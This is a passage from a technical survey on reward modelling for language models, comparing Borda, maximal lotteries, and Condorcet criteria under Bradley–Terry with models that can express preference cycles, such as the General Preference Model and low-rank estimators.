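So far we have treated the maximal lottery as the correct answer and judged Bradley–Terry by how far it departs from that lottery. Someone who prefers the Borda winner can reject that standard. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule. On that view, neither the Bradley–Terry likelihood nor the equilibrium is neutral, and both need a defence.

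Borda's choice of B is easy to defend in the 51–49 example. Replacing A with B gives 49 people their first choice instead of their last, and 41 people their second choice instead of their first. Only ten people move from their first choice to their last. The maximal lottery picks A regardless, because A has a majority against each rival. Borda counts the size of every majority, so B's 90% win over C can outweigh its 49% result against A.

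Borda picks the option with the best chance against an opponent drawn at random from the others, while the maximal lottery is chosen to do as well as possible against the opponent most likely to beat it. In the 51–49 example, B wins 69.5% of comparisons with a random opponent and A wins 51%. B seems the better choice because it loses to A by only 51 to 49.

The trade-off is worse in the running example. C wins 60% of its comparisons with a random rival and B wins 55%, so picking C, as Borda does, gains five percentage points on average. But C wins only 30% against its worst opponent, while B wins 40% against its own, so picking C loses ten points in the worst case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether B will be available as an alternative. A language model that can write C can usually write B as well, and a user who sees both will usually prefer B.

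Borda also responds more predictably to added support. If everyone came to prefer C to A, C's Borda score would rise from 0.60 to 0.65, but its weight in the maximal lottery would fall. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* credits Borda with similar strong guarantees, including Pareto optimality, which means that an option everyone prefers to another ranks above it. It also notes that Borda lacks pairwise majority consistency, meaning that even when the majority preferences form a ranking, Borda may return a different one.

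Borda is clearly right when all annotators value the responses in the same way and each judgement includes some random error of the same size. A response with a higher underlying value then has a better chance against every opponent, so it also has a higher average win rate. This holds even if the errors are normally distributed, as in Thurstone's model, which makes Bradley–Terry slightly misspecified. In this setting, a 90% win rate also indicates a large difference in value, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

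When annotators disagree instead of making mistakes, a win rate measures only how many of them prefer an option, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but a minority needs that information badly. If 80% of users vote against it, it loses under both Borda and the maximal lottery, because neither rule can recover how strongly each user feels from comparisons that didn't record it. Borda does use the size of each majority, but that need not match the strength of any individual's preference.

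The group's averages are also easy to manipulate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the 51–49 example, suppose the 41 people who honestly rank A, B, C report A, C, B instead. B's share against C falls from 90% to 49%. The sums of win probabilities become 1.02 for A, 0.98 for B and 1.00 for C, so their favourite, A, now wins. Under the maximal lottery they would not need to misreport, because it already chose A from their honest rankings.

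Near-copies of a response cause similar trouble without anyone intending it. If we add a duplicate of C to the running example and the two copies tie, B's sum rises to 1.8, because it now beats two opponents 70% of the time. C's sum rises only to 1.7, so the fit switches from C to B. The maximal lottery keeps A at 2/7 and B at 4/7, and divides C's 1/7 between the copies. Hays and colleagues show that duplicates can matter even when Bradley–Terry describes voters perfectly, because each copy gets its own random set of votes and a developer needs only one copy to do well by chance. Unlimited data would remove that advantage, but the fit would still switch from C to B.

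A more practical defence is that developers need not choose the top-scored response every time. With a KL penalty of weight 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). In the running example, it chooses A 21% of the time, B 37% and C 42%. This mixture is harder to beat than a policy that always answers C. B is the response most likely to beat the mixture, and it wins 56% of the time, compared with 70% against C alone. However, the mixture still favours C and is not the maximal lottery.

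Xiao and colleagues defend policies of this sort on grounds of fairness. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, they argue, a model should produce it 60% of the time, so that the other 40% are not ignored. They show that a distribution with this property for every pair exists if and only if Bradley–Terry describes the preferences exactly. The argument for using scores is therefore strongest when the model is correctly specified. It also counts against any rule that always chooses the majority's favourite, including the maximal lottery.

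### When RLHF satisfies majority criteria

Xiao and colleagues also defend standard RLHF by its critics' own criteria. Its reward model can miss a Condorcet winner, but they argue that the usual way of collecting data prevents this, which would explain why RLHF works well in practice. Their result concerns Condorcet consistency, which requires any Condorcet winner to come first, and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fit to return the majority ranking whenever the majorities form one.

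The key assumption is that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may handle different pairs, and the recorded choices may form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because a second label for each pair would roughly double the cost. They cite OpenAI's procedure, in which an annotator ranked four to nine responses to each prompt and the ranking supplied all the pairwise comparisons.

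Under this assumption both criteria hold, and the Borda result explains why. Every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's sum of win probabilities is its number of wins. Among n responses, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at most n − 2 because it lost to the Condorcet winner. If the majorities form a complete ranking, the numbers of wins run from n − 1 down to 0 in the same order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists both the Borda and Condorcet results, which are consistent because, with one label per pair, the two rules agree whenever a Condorcet winner exists.

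The theorem's guarantee, however, applies to the winner among the recorded labels, which may differ from the population's winner. This could happen in the 51–49 example if a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair.

| Recorded result | 51–49 example | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| A wins both its comparisons | 26% | 6% |
| B wins both its comparisons | 44% | 28% |
| C wins both its comparisons | 5% | 27% |
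| The labels form a cycle | 25% | 39% |

RLHF meets the criterion in every row because it always picks the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels if there is one. But in the 51–49 example, it picks A, the population's Condorcet winner, only about a quarter of the time, and picks B more often than A. If one annotator ranks all three responses, A comes first 51% of the time and B 49%, because the fit copies that annotator's favourite. In the running example, the population has no Condorcet winner, so the criterion imposes no requirement, but a single round of labels produces one 61% of the time.

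The assumption also treats each prompt separately, but a reward model is trained on many prompts, and developers rely on it to generalise between them. If a thousand similar prompts each offer versions of A, B and C with one label per pair, a network that memorised every label would behave as the theorem describes. But if the network learned what the prompts have in common, it would in effect be fitting win rates near 51% and 90%, and the Borda result would apply to those. The one-label condition therefore does less to preserve the majority's choice the better the reward model generalises.

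Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority criteria "largely incidental", a by-product of tight labelling budgets. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose replacing those labels with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting Bradley–Terry. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many majority comparisons they win, which is Copeland's voting rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that with complete rankings from all annotators, this version satisfies both criteria and Pareto optimality, and ranks first any response that more than half of the annotators put first.

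The change corrects the error in the 51–49 example, where A wins two majority comparisons, B one and C none. It also corrects the five-annotator example, where the fitted reward is highest for y₁ although three of the five annotators rank y₃ first. Borda gives y₁ seven wins and y₃ six, whereas counting majority comparisons gives y₃ two wins and y₁ one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same pattern of rankings to argue against RLHF.

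The repair needs a lot of data when opinion is closely divided. If the true share favouring A over B is 51%, a developer would need about 6,800 labels for that one pair to be 95% sure that the majority of the sample favours A. The repair also discards the sizes of the majorities, and the main argument for Borda was that it uses them. Nor does the repair help with a cycle. In the running example, each response wins one majority comparison, so the three scores are equal, as they are for a balanced cycle.

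## The case for models that can express cycles

Xiao and colleagues' repair leaves A, B and C with equal scores because no set of scores can represent a cycle. Munos and colleagues instead use a preference model without scores. It takes a prompt and two responses and returns a probability for that pair, so its probabilities for A, B and C need not fit a ranking. This matters because an equilibrium method can respond only to cycles that its preference model can represent. If a developer gives it a Bradley–Terry model and no penalty, it ends at the top-scored response, which ordinary RLHF would reach without computing an equilibrium.

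Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to small changes in the mix of annotators. In their example with three annotator types, a small change in the mix switches the Bradley–Terry policy from one response to another, but reducing type 1's share by ε changes each response's equilibrium probability by at most ε. This advantage holds only while the preferences form a cycle. Once there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery also changes abruptly, putting all its probability on that response.

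### A free estimate for every pair

The simplest model without scores gives each pair its own parameter and estimates it as the fraction of comparisons that one option won. The log-likelihood then splits into one term per pair, and the comparison frequency n(i, j) only multiplies its own pair's term. The frequency affects the estimate's precision but not the value it approaches as comparisons accumulate, so any frequency above zero is enough.

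In the balanced cycle with 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C and 10 of C with A, Bradley–Terry ranked A first. When each pair's win rate is estimated separately, all three estimates have an expected value of 60%. The estimate for C against A has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for the other two, and more data reduces all three errors.

The free model's weakness is that, without transitivity, it has no basis for inferring anything about pairs missing from the data, as Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose annotators in the running example never compare C with A. Bradley–Terry fills the gap by adding the other two log-odds, which gives the wrong winner for that pair. The free model has no estimate for it. If a developer enters a margin of zero, as Khalaf and colleagues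 do on leaderboards, A beats B and ties with C. Choosing A every time is then a maximal lottery, and no maximal lottery gives B any weight, although the maximal lottery for the true preferences gives B a weight of 4/7.

With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairwise probabilities to estimate, and a new response from the language model has no comparison data at all, so some assumption has to connect the pairs. Makhijani and Ugander describe an estimator by Sourav Chatterjee that keeps a separate probability for each pair and still has a guaranteed error bound, but the guarantee requires strong stochastic transitivity, which excludes cycles.

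### Networks that take both responses as input

A neural network that reads the text can estimate the probability that one summary is preferred to another, even when no annotator has seen either, because it has learned from similar summaries. Munos and colleagues start from a language model that already answers questions such as which of two summaries is better, then train it on human choices. The prompt describes the network as an expert rater, includes the source text and both summaries, and instructs it to answer 1 or 2.

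They describe the result as "essentially invariant" to the distribution of the training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output for each pair is its true probability, for the same reason as with free estimates. In the previous section, each of A, B and C could win under Bradley–Terry, depending on which response the language model wrote most often. An ideal two-input network would return 60%, 70% and 90% in all three cases. A real network has limited data and capacity, so it will tend to fit common pairs better than rare ones.

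A model that can express cycles also has more to learn. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, contrast models that learn a utility for each option, which have transitivity built in, with models that learn a function of two options. The second kind has to learn transitivity from examples where it holds, which they warn takes a substantial amount of data.

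Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise two practical objections in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. One is that the model's output depends on the order of the responses. A language model processes text from left to right and keeps track of positions, so it treats the first response differently from the second. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues still find the output "highly asymmetric". Suppose a network gives A a 70% chance against B when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. The pair can have only one payoff, so a developer can average the two figures to get 60%, which requires running the network twice.

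The other objection is that pairwise comparison takes more compute. Comparing K responses with each other takes K(K − 1)/2 runs, or K(K − 1) with both orders, whereas a reward model needs only K. With both orders, 8 responses take 56 runs and 100 take 9,900. How much this matters depends on the algorithm. Munos and colleagues draw two responses at each training step and compare them once, which avoids the quadratic growth. The growth does affect a developer who ranks a large batch or compares every response in a group with every other.

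### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model to express cycles using roughly as much compute as a reward model. It processes each response once, together with the prompt, and outputs a preference embedding, a vector of 2k numbers. It then makes all comparisons by arithmetic on these vectors.

The 2k numbers form k pairs, and each pair is a point in a plane. Write (a(i), b(i)) for the point of response i in one plane. The model applies the matrix

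| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |

which turns (a, b) into (−b, a), a quarter turn anticlockwise. The full operator is a matrix of size 2k by 2k with k of these blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it rotates each plane separately. To score i against j, the model rotates i's vector and takes its inner product with j's. In one plane this gives a(i)·b(j) − b(i)·a(j). The total is

s(i ≻ j) = Σ λ_l(x) · [a_l(i)·b_l(j) − b_l(i)·a_l(j)], summed over planes l = 1, …, k,

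and the predicted probability that i beats j is σ(s(i ≻ j)), so s is the model's log-odds. (Zhang and colleagues also write the formula with the opposite sign. Mirror-image vectors then give the same scores.)

A small additional component, the scale gate, computes the non-negative weights λ_l(x) from the prompt x alone, so a plane can count heavily for one prompt and hardly at all for another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes may capture qualities such as helpfulness or style. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use three planes, which they describe as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

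Swapping i and j changes the sign of every bracket, so the two probabilities for a pair add up to exactly one, and a response has a 50% chance against itself. For 8 responses, the network runs 8 times, once for each. The 28 pairs still have to be scored, but each score takes only a few multiplications.

Bradley–Terry is a special case of the general model with one plane. If each response i has the vector (r(i), c), where c is a positive constant, the score is r(i)·c − c·r(j) = c·(r(i) − r(j)). With c = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The general model reduces to a ranking here because the second coordinate is the same for every response.

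### Three vectors and a cycle

If responses are represented by unit vectors in a single plane with weight 1, the score of response i over response j is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j. Each response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three responses can therefore form a cycle in which each beats the next.

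Place A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, which gives these coordinates:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The scores are then:

- A over B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each of the three responses beats the next in the cycle with probability σ(0.866), about 70%, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. The prompt's weight sets the strength of the cycle. A weight of 3 raises all three win probabilities to 93%, and a weight of 0 makes them 50%.

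Three vectors in one plane form a cycle exactly when the triangle formed by their endpoints contains the origin. The endpoints of the Bradley–Terry vectors all lie on a horizontal line at height c, so no three of them can form a triangle that contains the origin.

The running example also fits in one plane if the vectors can have unequal lengths. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 0.405) and C be (−2.09, −2.20). The scores are 0.41 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 2.20 for C over A, which match the true log-odds. A solver given the corresponding probabilities returns weights of 2/7 on A, 4/7 on B and 1/7 on C. Zhang and colleagues' implementation rescales every vector to length one, so it needs a second plane to represent this cycle.

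### How much the embedding can express

Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any table of log-odds among n options if the vectors have 2n coordinates. The only requirement is that each entry changes sign when its two options swap places, which is always true of log-odds. They note that Balduzzi and colleagues had proved similar results.

The proof assigns each option X its own plane. X sits at (1, 0) in that plane, and every other option Y sits at (0, s), where s is half the log-odds of X over Y. In the running example, A's log-odds over B are 0.405. In A's plane, A is at (1, 0) and B is at (0, 0.203), which contributes 0.203 to A's score against B. In B's plane, B is at (1, 0) and A is at (0, −0.203), which contributes another 0.203. C's plane contributes 0 because A and B both have a first coordinate of 0 there. The total is 0.405, as required.

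This shows that the formula can represent any pattern of preferences, but the construction essentially copies the table into the vectors. It uses 2n numbers for each of n options, which is more than the table contains. When n is even, a second theorem halves this requirement by splitting the table into n/2 independent rotations. The number of coordinates needed still grows with the number of options. Zhang and colleagues train models with between 2 and 8 coordinates, so their models cannot express every table. The theorem also concerns options whose log-odds are already known. Any ability to place a new response correctly comes from the language model that computes the vectors.

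### Older matchup models and a low-rank alternative

The algebra is older than its use in alignment. Umer and colleagues trace it to work in decision theory that replaced a utility for each option with a function that takes two options and changes sign when their order is swapped. Statisticians and computer scientists later fitted such functions to sports and games.

Makhijani and Ugander describe a 2005 extension of Bradley–Terry by David Causeur and François Husson that gives each player a point in a plane. The distance between two points determines how lopsided the match is, but the winner of each pair has to be taken from the data. The 2016 Blade-Chest model, by Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims, doesn't need the winner to be supplied. It gives each player an attack vector (the blade) and a defence vector (the chest). A player's score is the player's blade against the opponent's chest,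 minus the opponent's blade against the player's chest. The model can also add an ordinary Bradley–Terry score for each player. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) likewise separates a ranking from a cycle in preferences over language model responses.

*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) replaced Blade-Chest's fixed pairing of coordinates with a learned matrix and showed that one version of Blade-Chest is a special case. If the blade holds the first coordinate of every plane and the chest holds the second, that version has the same formula as the General Preference Model with all weights equal to one, apart from the sign convention. Zhang and colleagues added a language model that produces the vectors from text and the weights from the prompt. The earlier models learn a separate vector for each player, so they have no learned vector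 for a player who has no matches.

Duan and colleagues also show why an ordinary accuracy score can miss a cycle. In their example, five players meet in eight of the ten possible pairings. A transitive model gets two of the eight wrong, but those two account for only 6 of 96 games, so its accuracy is 64.6%, compared with 66.7% if it had all eight right. The equilibrium changes much more, because the model predicts that player 1 beats everyone, and player 1 therefore gets all the probability. In the data, player 1 loses two games out of three to player 3, who loses to player 2, who loses to player 1.

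Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, go back to free estimates but assume that a few patterns explain most of the table of log-odds, which they estimate all at once. This assumption is weak enough to allow cycles. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns in it. A Bradley–Terry table has rank 2, and a table from k planes has rank at most 2k. Lee and Chen limit the nuclear norm instead of fixing the rank. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the size of the patterns, so limiting it allows a few strong patterns along with many weak ones.

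With high probability, the mean squared error of Lee and Chen's estimated probabilities is at most a constant times C·√(1/(pn)), where n is the number of players, p is the lowest comparison rate for any pair, and C sets the limit on the nuclear norm. With C and p fixed, quadrupling the number of players halves the bound. Lee and Chen prove that no method can improve on this error rate in general. The result assumes that all pairs are compared at similar rates, but they state that a version with a different error rate holds when they are not.

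On professional matches in StarCraft II, a strategy video game, the method predicted 76.6% of held-out results correctly, against 71.3% for Bradley–Terry, even though only 1.9% of the possible pairs among the 1,958 players had met. More than 70% of the triples in the fitted table violated the paper's transitivity condition, which is stricter than the absence of cycles. On men's professional tennis, Bradley–Terry was slightly better, with 65.8% against 65.2%. The comparison suggests that a flexible model predicts much better when strengths depend on the opponent and only slightly worse when they don't. But both tests used a fixed set of players with many recorded matches. The method estimates one entry per pair and cannot fill in the row for a newly written response.

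### The CyclicPreference test

To test whether the General Preference Model can learn cycles from text, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets called CyclicPreference. They started from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes between pairs. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They recorded the three winners as ordinary preferences. Each dataset leaves out one of the four criteria and contains 216 to 363 instances.

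Both models were trained from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, for 50 passes through the data. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly on all four datasets. Bradley–Terry scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

A ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so its accuracy is at most 66.7% when all three pairs count equally. Of the six possible rankings, three match two preferences and three match one, so a ranking chosen at random averages 50%. Zhang and colleagues compare Bradley–Terry's results to random guessing, but on three of the datasets its accuracy was closer to the highest possible with a single score than to 50%.

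The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same dataset. A perfect score after 50 passes through a few hundred instances shows that the model can store cycles and that ordinary training can find suitable vectors, but it is weak evidence that the model would predict cycles correctly on unfamiliar prompts. The datasets also contain only cycles, which the researchers created by switching criteria from pair to pair. No single group of people with consistent rankings could produce these cycles, because the group's three preference probabilities could sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 3. Zhang and colleagues also used RewardBench and AlpacaEval, which are broader tests of whether the model helps in practice.

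### No concave likelihood

The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave, so it has no separate peaks, and an algorithm that keeps moving uphill approaches the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that a parametric model that can express a cycle cannot have a concave log-likelihood. Their theorem covers any model that gives each option a list of parameters and applies the same function to the parameters of every pair of options. That includes Blade-Chest and the General Preference Model's scoring rule for a fixed prompt.

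A short version of the argument is to average the three comparisons in a cycle. Let A, B and C also stand for the options' parameters, and suppose f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) are all above one half. The first inputs (A, B and C) and the second inputs (B, C and A) have the same average, m. If the logarithm of f were concave, f(m, m) would be at least the geometric mean of the three values, and therefore above one half. But f(m, m) compares two options with identical parameters, so it must be exactly one half.

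The three vectors at 120° show the problem. Rotating all of them by 180° leaves the angles between them unchanged, so both sets of vectors fit the data equally well. Halfway between the two sets, every vector is zero and the model gives each comparison a probability of 50%. This midpoint fits worse than either set, which cannot happen on a concave surface. Training that started there would never move, because each vector's gradient is a combination of the other vectors, which are all zero. Under Bradley–Terry, by contrast, the average of two best fits is always another best fit.

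The log-likelihood in Lee and Chen's method is concave in its parameters. This is consistent with the theorem because those parameters are the entries of the table, one for each pair. The same is true of the free estimates. A model can therefore express cycles and have a concave log-likelihood, but only by giving up the parameters for individual options that would let it score a new response.

Losing the guarantee of reaching the best fit matters less for language models than it sounds, because developers already train without it. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is concave in the scores, but a deep network computes those scores, and the likelihood is generally not concave in the network's weights. Developers who switch to an embedding do lose a simple account of what a good fit looks like. The score equations determine which option a misspecified Bradley–Terry model ranks first and how the comparison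 frequencies affect that choice, whereas the result of fitting an embedding with too few planes may also depend on where training started.

### Log-odds instead of probabilities

Even a model that expresses the cycle perfectly doesn't guarantee the maximal lottery, because the result also depends on the payoff the developer chooses. Munos and colleagues use the preference probability and stress that they don't apply a non-linear transformation to it. Zhang and colleagues pair their model with General Preference Optimization, a training method that uses the log-odds. They point out that log-odds can take any value, like the reward in RLHF, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

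With log-odds as payoffs, the three-option rule still applies, so each option's weight is proportional to the log-odds between the other two. In the running example, the weights for A, B and C are in the ratio 0.85 to 2.20 to 0.41, which moves the equilibrium from about (0.29, 0.57, 0.14) to about (0.25, 0.64, 0.12). The equilibrium puts more weight on B because C's win over A is now larger relative to the other two wins, which makes C a bigger threat to anyone who plays A.

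A beats the new lottery 51.7% of the time, while no option beats the maximal lottery more than half the time. The gap grows as one preference approaches certainty. The following table shows this for different strengths of the preference for C over A.

| C over A | Equilibrium with margins (A, B, C) | Equilibrium with log-odds (A, B, C) | A's win rate against the log-odds equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
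| 70% | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.19 | 50.2% |
| 90% | 0.29, 0.57, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.64, 0.12 | 51.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.25, 0.62, 0.13 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 56.0% |

The extreme values are also the hardest to estimate. Preferences of 99% and 99.9% have log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9, but in a hundred comparisons they differ by about one lost vote. Their margins, 0.98 and 0.998, are almost the same. Rescaling the vectors to length one prevents infinite payoffs because no score can then exceed the largest weight, but that cap partly determines the payoff for a nearly unanimous preference.

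The choice between margins and log-odds as the payoff matters only when a cycle at the top has preferences of unequal strength. Margins and log-odds have the same sign, so a Condorcet winner gets all the probability with either payoff, and options outside the top cycle get none. In a balanced cycle of three options, each gets one third with either payoff.

If Bradley–Terry is correct, a response's average log-odds against any opponent is its own score minus a constant, so General Preference Optimization has the same objective as ordinary RLHF. As with Borda, giving large majorities extra weight makes sense if annotators share the same values and differ only by random error. If the percentages instead measure how many people hold each view, it is hard to justify giving so much weight to the last few people who join a large majority.

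The training method, not the embedding, changes the equilibrium. Applying σ to the General Preference Model's scores recovers the probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues note that their model also works with Nash learning and other methods. Their convergence theorem for General Preference Optimization concerns the game with log-odds payoffs and applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. Umer and colleagues move further from the original game. In each plane, they average a response's score against the rest of its group. They then rescale the planes to equal variance and add them using the prompt's weights. They do this to stop a policy from exploiting a single quality such as length. But the rescaled sum is neither a probability nor the model's log-odds, so a policy trained on it need not approach the maximal lottery, even if every fitted preference is correct.

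## The case for storing a ranking and a cycle separately

A preference embedding with only a few coordinates, like those Zhang and colleagues train, is also misspecified. It can represent a cycle and still miss an option that clearly beats everything in the cycle, although Bradley–Terry would find that winner. This is the main reason for giving each option a score and storing the cycles in a separate component.

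### What fits in one plane

In an embedding with a single plane, the options that any option beats all lie on one side of a line through the origin. Three vectors form a cycle only if their triangle contains the origin, so there is never a cycle among the options that a given option beats or, for the same reason, among those that beat it.

In mathematics, a tournament is a record of which option wins each pair, with no ties. It is locally transitive if every option has the property just described. Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021), in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, prove that this is the only restriction, so every locally transitive tournament has a table of rank 2, the kind one plane produces, with the right winner for every pair. The theorem covers who wins each pair but not by how much.

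Rajkumar and colleagues start their proof from a ranking. Bradley–Terry's vectors all lie on a horizontal line, and reversing one option's vector reverses all of that option's comparisons and no others. In the ranking A, C, B, reversing C's vector makes C beat A and lose to B, while A still beats B, which is the cycle in the running example. They show that every locally transitive tournament can be made from a ranking by reversing the vectors of some group of options.

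A tournament is too complex to represent in one plane if and only if it contains a three-option cycle whose members all lose to a fourth option or all beat a fourth option.

Many real tournaments avoid these patterns, though the patterns are not rare. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 114 tournaments of 5 to 23 options each, drawn from data on election candidates, sushi, cars and other subjects. Two thirds of them, 76, were locally transitive, a count that includes any tournament with no cycle. Their method guaranteed a representation in 4 or 6 coordinates for the others that had at most nine options. However, some tournaments on n options need at least about √n coordinates, so no fixed number is enough for every set of responses.

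### A winner above the cycle

If we add an option D to the running example, and annotators prefer it to each of A, B and C 60% of the time, then D is a Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always chooses it. Bradley–Terry also gives D the highest score when every pair appears equally often, because D's win probabilities sum to 1.8, compared with 1.6 for C, 1.5 for B and 1.1 for A.

A one-plane embedding cannot hold both the cycle and D's three wins. The scoring formula makes the conflict explicit. For any four vectors in a plane,

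s(A ≻ B) · s(D ≻ C) + s(B ≻ C) · s(D ≻ A) + s(C ≻ A) · s(D ≻ B) = 0,

where s is the log-odds that the model predicts. If the model had all six winners right, every term would be positive and the sum could not be zero. At least one comparison has to give way.

With equal comparison frequencies and vectors of any length, the maximum-likelihood fit is as follows.

| Comparison | True probability | One-plane fit |
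|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 58% |
| B over C | 70% | 69% |
| C over A | 90% | 91% |
| D over A | 60% | 55% |
| D over B | 60% | 47% |
| D over C | 60% | 58% |

The fit reverses D's win over B because the equation multiplies the log-odds of D over B by those of C over A, which are the largest in the table. A small negative value for D over B is therefore enough to cancel the other two terms. Five of the six fitted probabilities are within five percentage points of the true values, but D is no longer a Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery for the fitted probabilities assigns only 49% to D, with 33% to B and 18% to A.

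An error about an option below the cycle changes the lottery much less. If D instead loses to each of the others 60–40, the best one-plane fit wrongly predicts that D beats B, but the lottery still gives D zero weight. The weights on A, B and C become 28%, 60% and 12%, compared with the correct 29%, 57% and 14%.

A second plane solves the problem. In the first plane, A, B and C keep the vectors that represent their cycle, and D sits at the origin, where it has no effect. In the second plane, D is at (0.41, 1) and the other three are at (0, 1). This gives D log-odds of 0.41 against each of them, or a 60% chance of being preferred, and doesn't affect the comparisons among A, B and C. These vectors are equivalent to Bradley–Terry scores of 0.41 for D and 0 for the rest, so one score each could replace the second plane.

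### Two further limits of small embeddings

The limits in this subsection are derivations from the embedding's scoring formula, not results quoted from the papers above.

One limit comes from giving every vector length one, as Zhang and colleagues' implementation does. If three such vectors in a single plane form a cycle, each of the three log-odds must be smaller than the sum of the other two. The angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are each less than 180° and add up to 360°. Subtracting each from 180° gives three positive angles that add up to 180°, so they are the angles of a triangle. The subtraction doesn't change the sines, and the log-odds are proportional to those sines. By the law of sines, the log-odds are therefore proportional to the triangle's sides, each of which is shorter than the sum of the other two.

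The running example violates this condition because 0.41 + 0.85 is less than 2.20. With A over B at 60% and B over C at 70%, the model could represent the cycle only if C beat A less than 77.8% of the time. The closest it can get to the true 60%, 70% and 90% is about 65%, 75% and 85%, which it approaches as the prompt's weight grows without limit. The lottery for those probabilities gives A 0.33, B 0.46 and C 0.20, instead of 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14. This error is milder than Bradley–Terry's because all three options keep some weight and B still has the most.

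When the payoffs are log-odds, as in the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, there is also a limit on how many options an equilibrium needs. If each option's vector has 2k coordinates, some equilibrium uses at most 2k + 1 options, however many responses the language model can write. That is at most three options for one plane and at most nine for eight coordinates. The scoring formula is linear in each vector, so an option's average payoff against a lottery depends only on the lottery's average vector. If two lotteries have the same average vector, each opponent gets the same average payoff against both, so if one is an equilibrium, the other is too. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of vectors with 2k coordinates is also an average of at most 2k + 1 of them, so any equilibrium can be replaced by one that uses no more than 2k + 1 options.

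For example, if five responses sit 72° apart on a circle, each beats the next two. Giving each a probability of one fifth is an equilibrium of the log-odds game, because the five vectors average to zero. Another equilibrium uses only the responses at 0°, 144° and 216°, with probabilities of about 0.45, 0.28 and 0.28, because their vectors also average to zero when weighted by these probabilities.

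This argument fails when the payoffs are probabilities or margins. A margin is a nonlinear function of the log-odds, so the average margin against a lottery is not the margin against its average vector. In the five-response example, the maximal lottery is unique and gives each response a probability of one fifth, even though all the vectors lie in one plane. Even with log-odds payoffs, the limit doesn't force a trained policy to use few responses. Training may reach one of the wider equilibria, though the log-odds game doesn't favor them.

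### Dividing the log-odds into a ranking and a remainder

D's position in the second plane suggests storing the ranking as a score and keeping the planes for whatever the score cannot express. Combinatorial Hodge theory, which studies flows on networks, provides an exact way to make this division. For each option i, let f(i) be the average of its log-odds against all the options, counting zero against itself. Then

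s(i ≻ j) = f(i) − f(j) + c(i, j),

where c(i, j) is the remainder. For any option i, the remainders against all the other options add up to zero.

In the running example, the scores are −0.60 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.45 for C.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

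Score differences sum to zero around a cycle, so the three log-odds' total of 3.45 comes entirely from the remainder. With only three options, the remainder must be the same for each pair, or 1.15. On its own, it is therefore a balanced cycle in which each option beats the next 76% of the time. The scores account for all the unevenness in the original cycle.

The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their products, summed over all pairs, equal zero. The sum of the squared log-odds therefore equals the sum of the squares of both parts. Here that total is 5.71, with 1.74 from the scores and 3.97, or about 70%, from the remainder.

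*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* restates the decomposition from Balduzzi and others' 2019 work on symmetric zero-sum games and proves that it is unique. If two sets of scores both leave remainders that average to zero, averaging over opponents shows that the two sets differ only by a constant.

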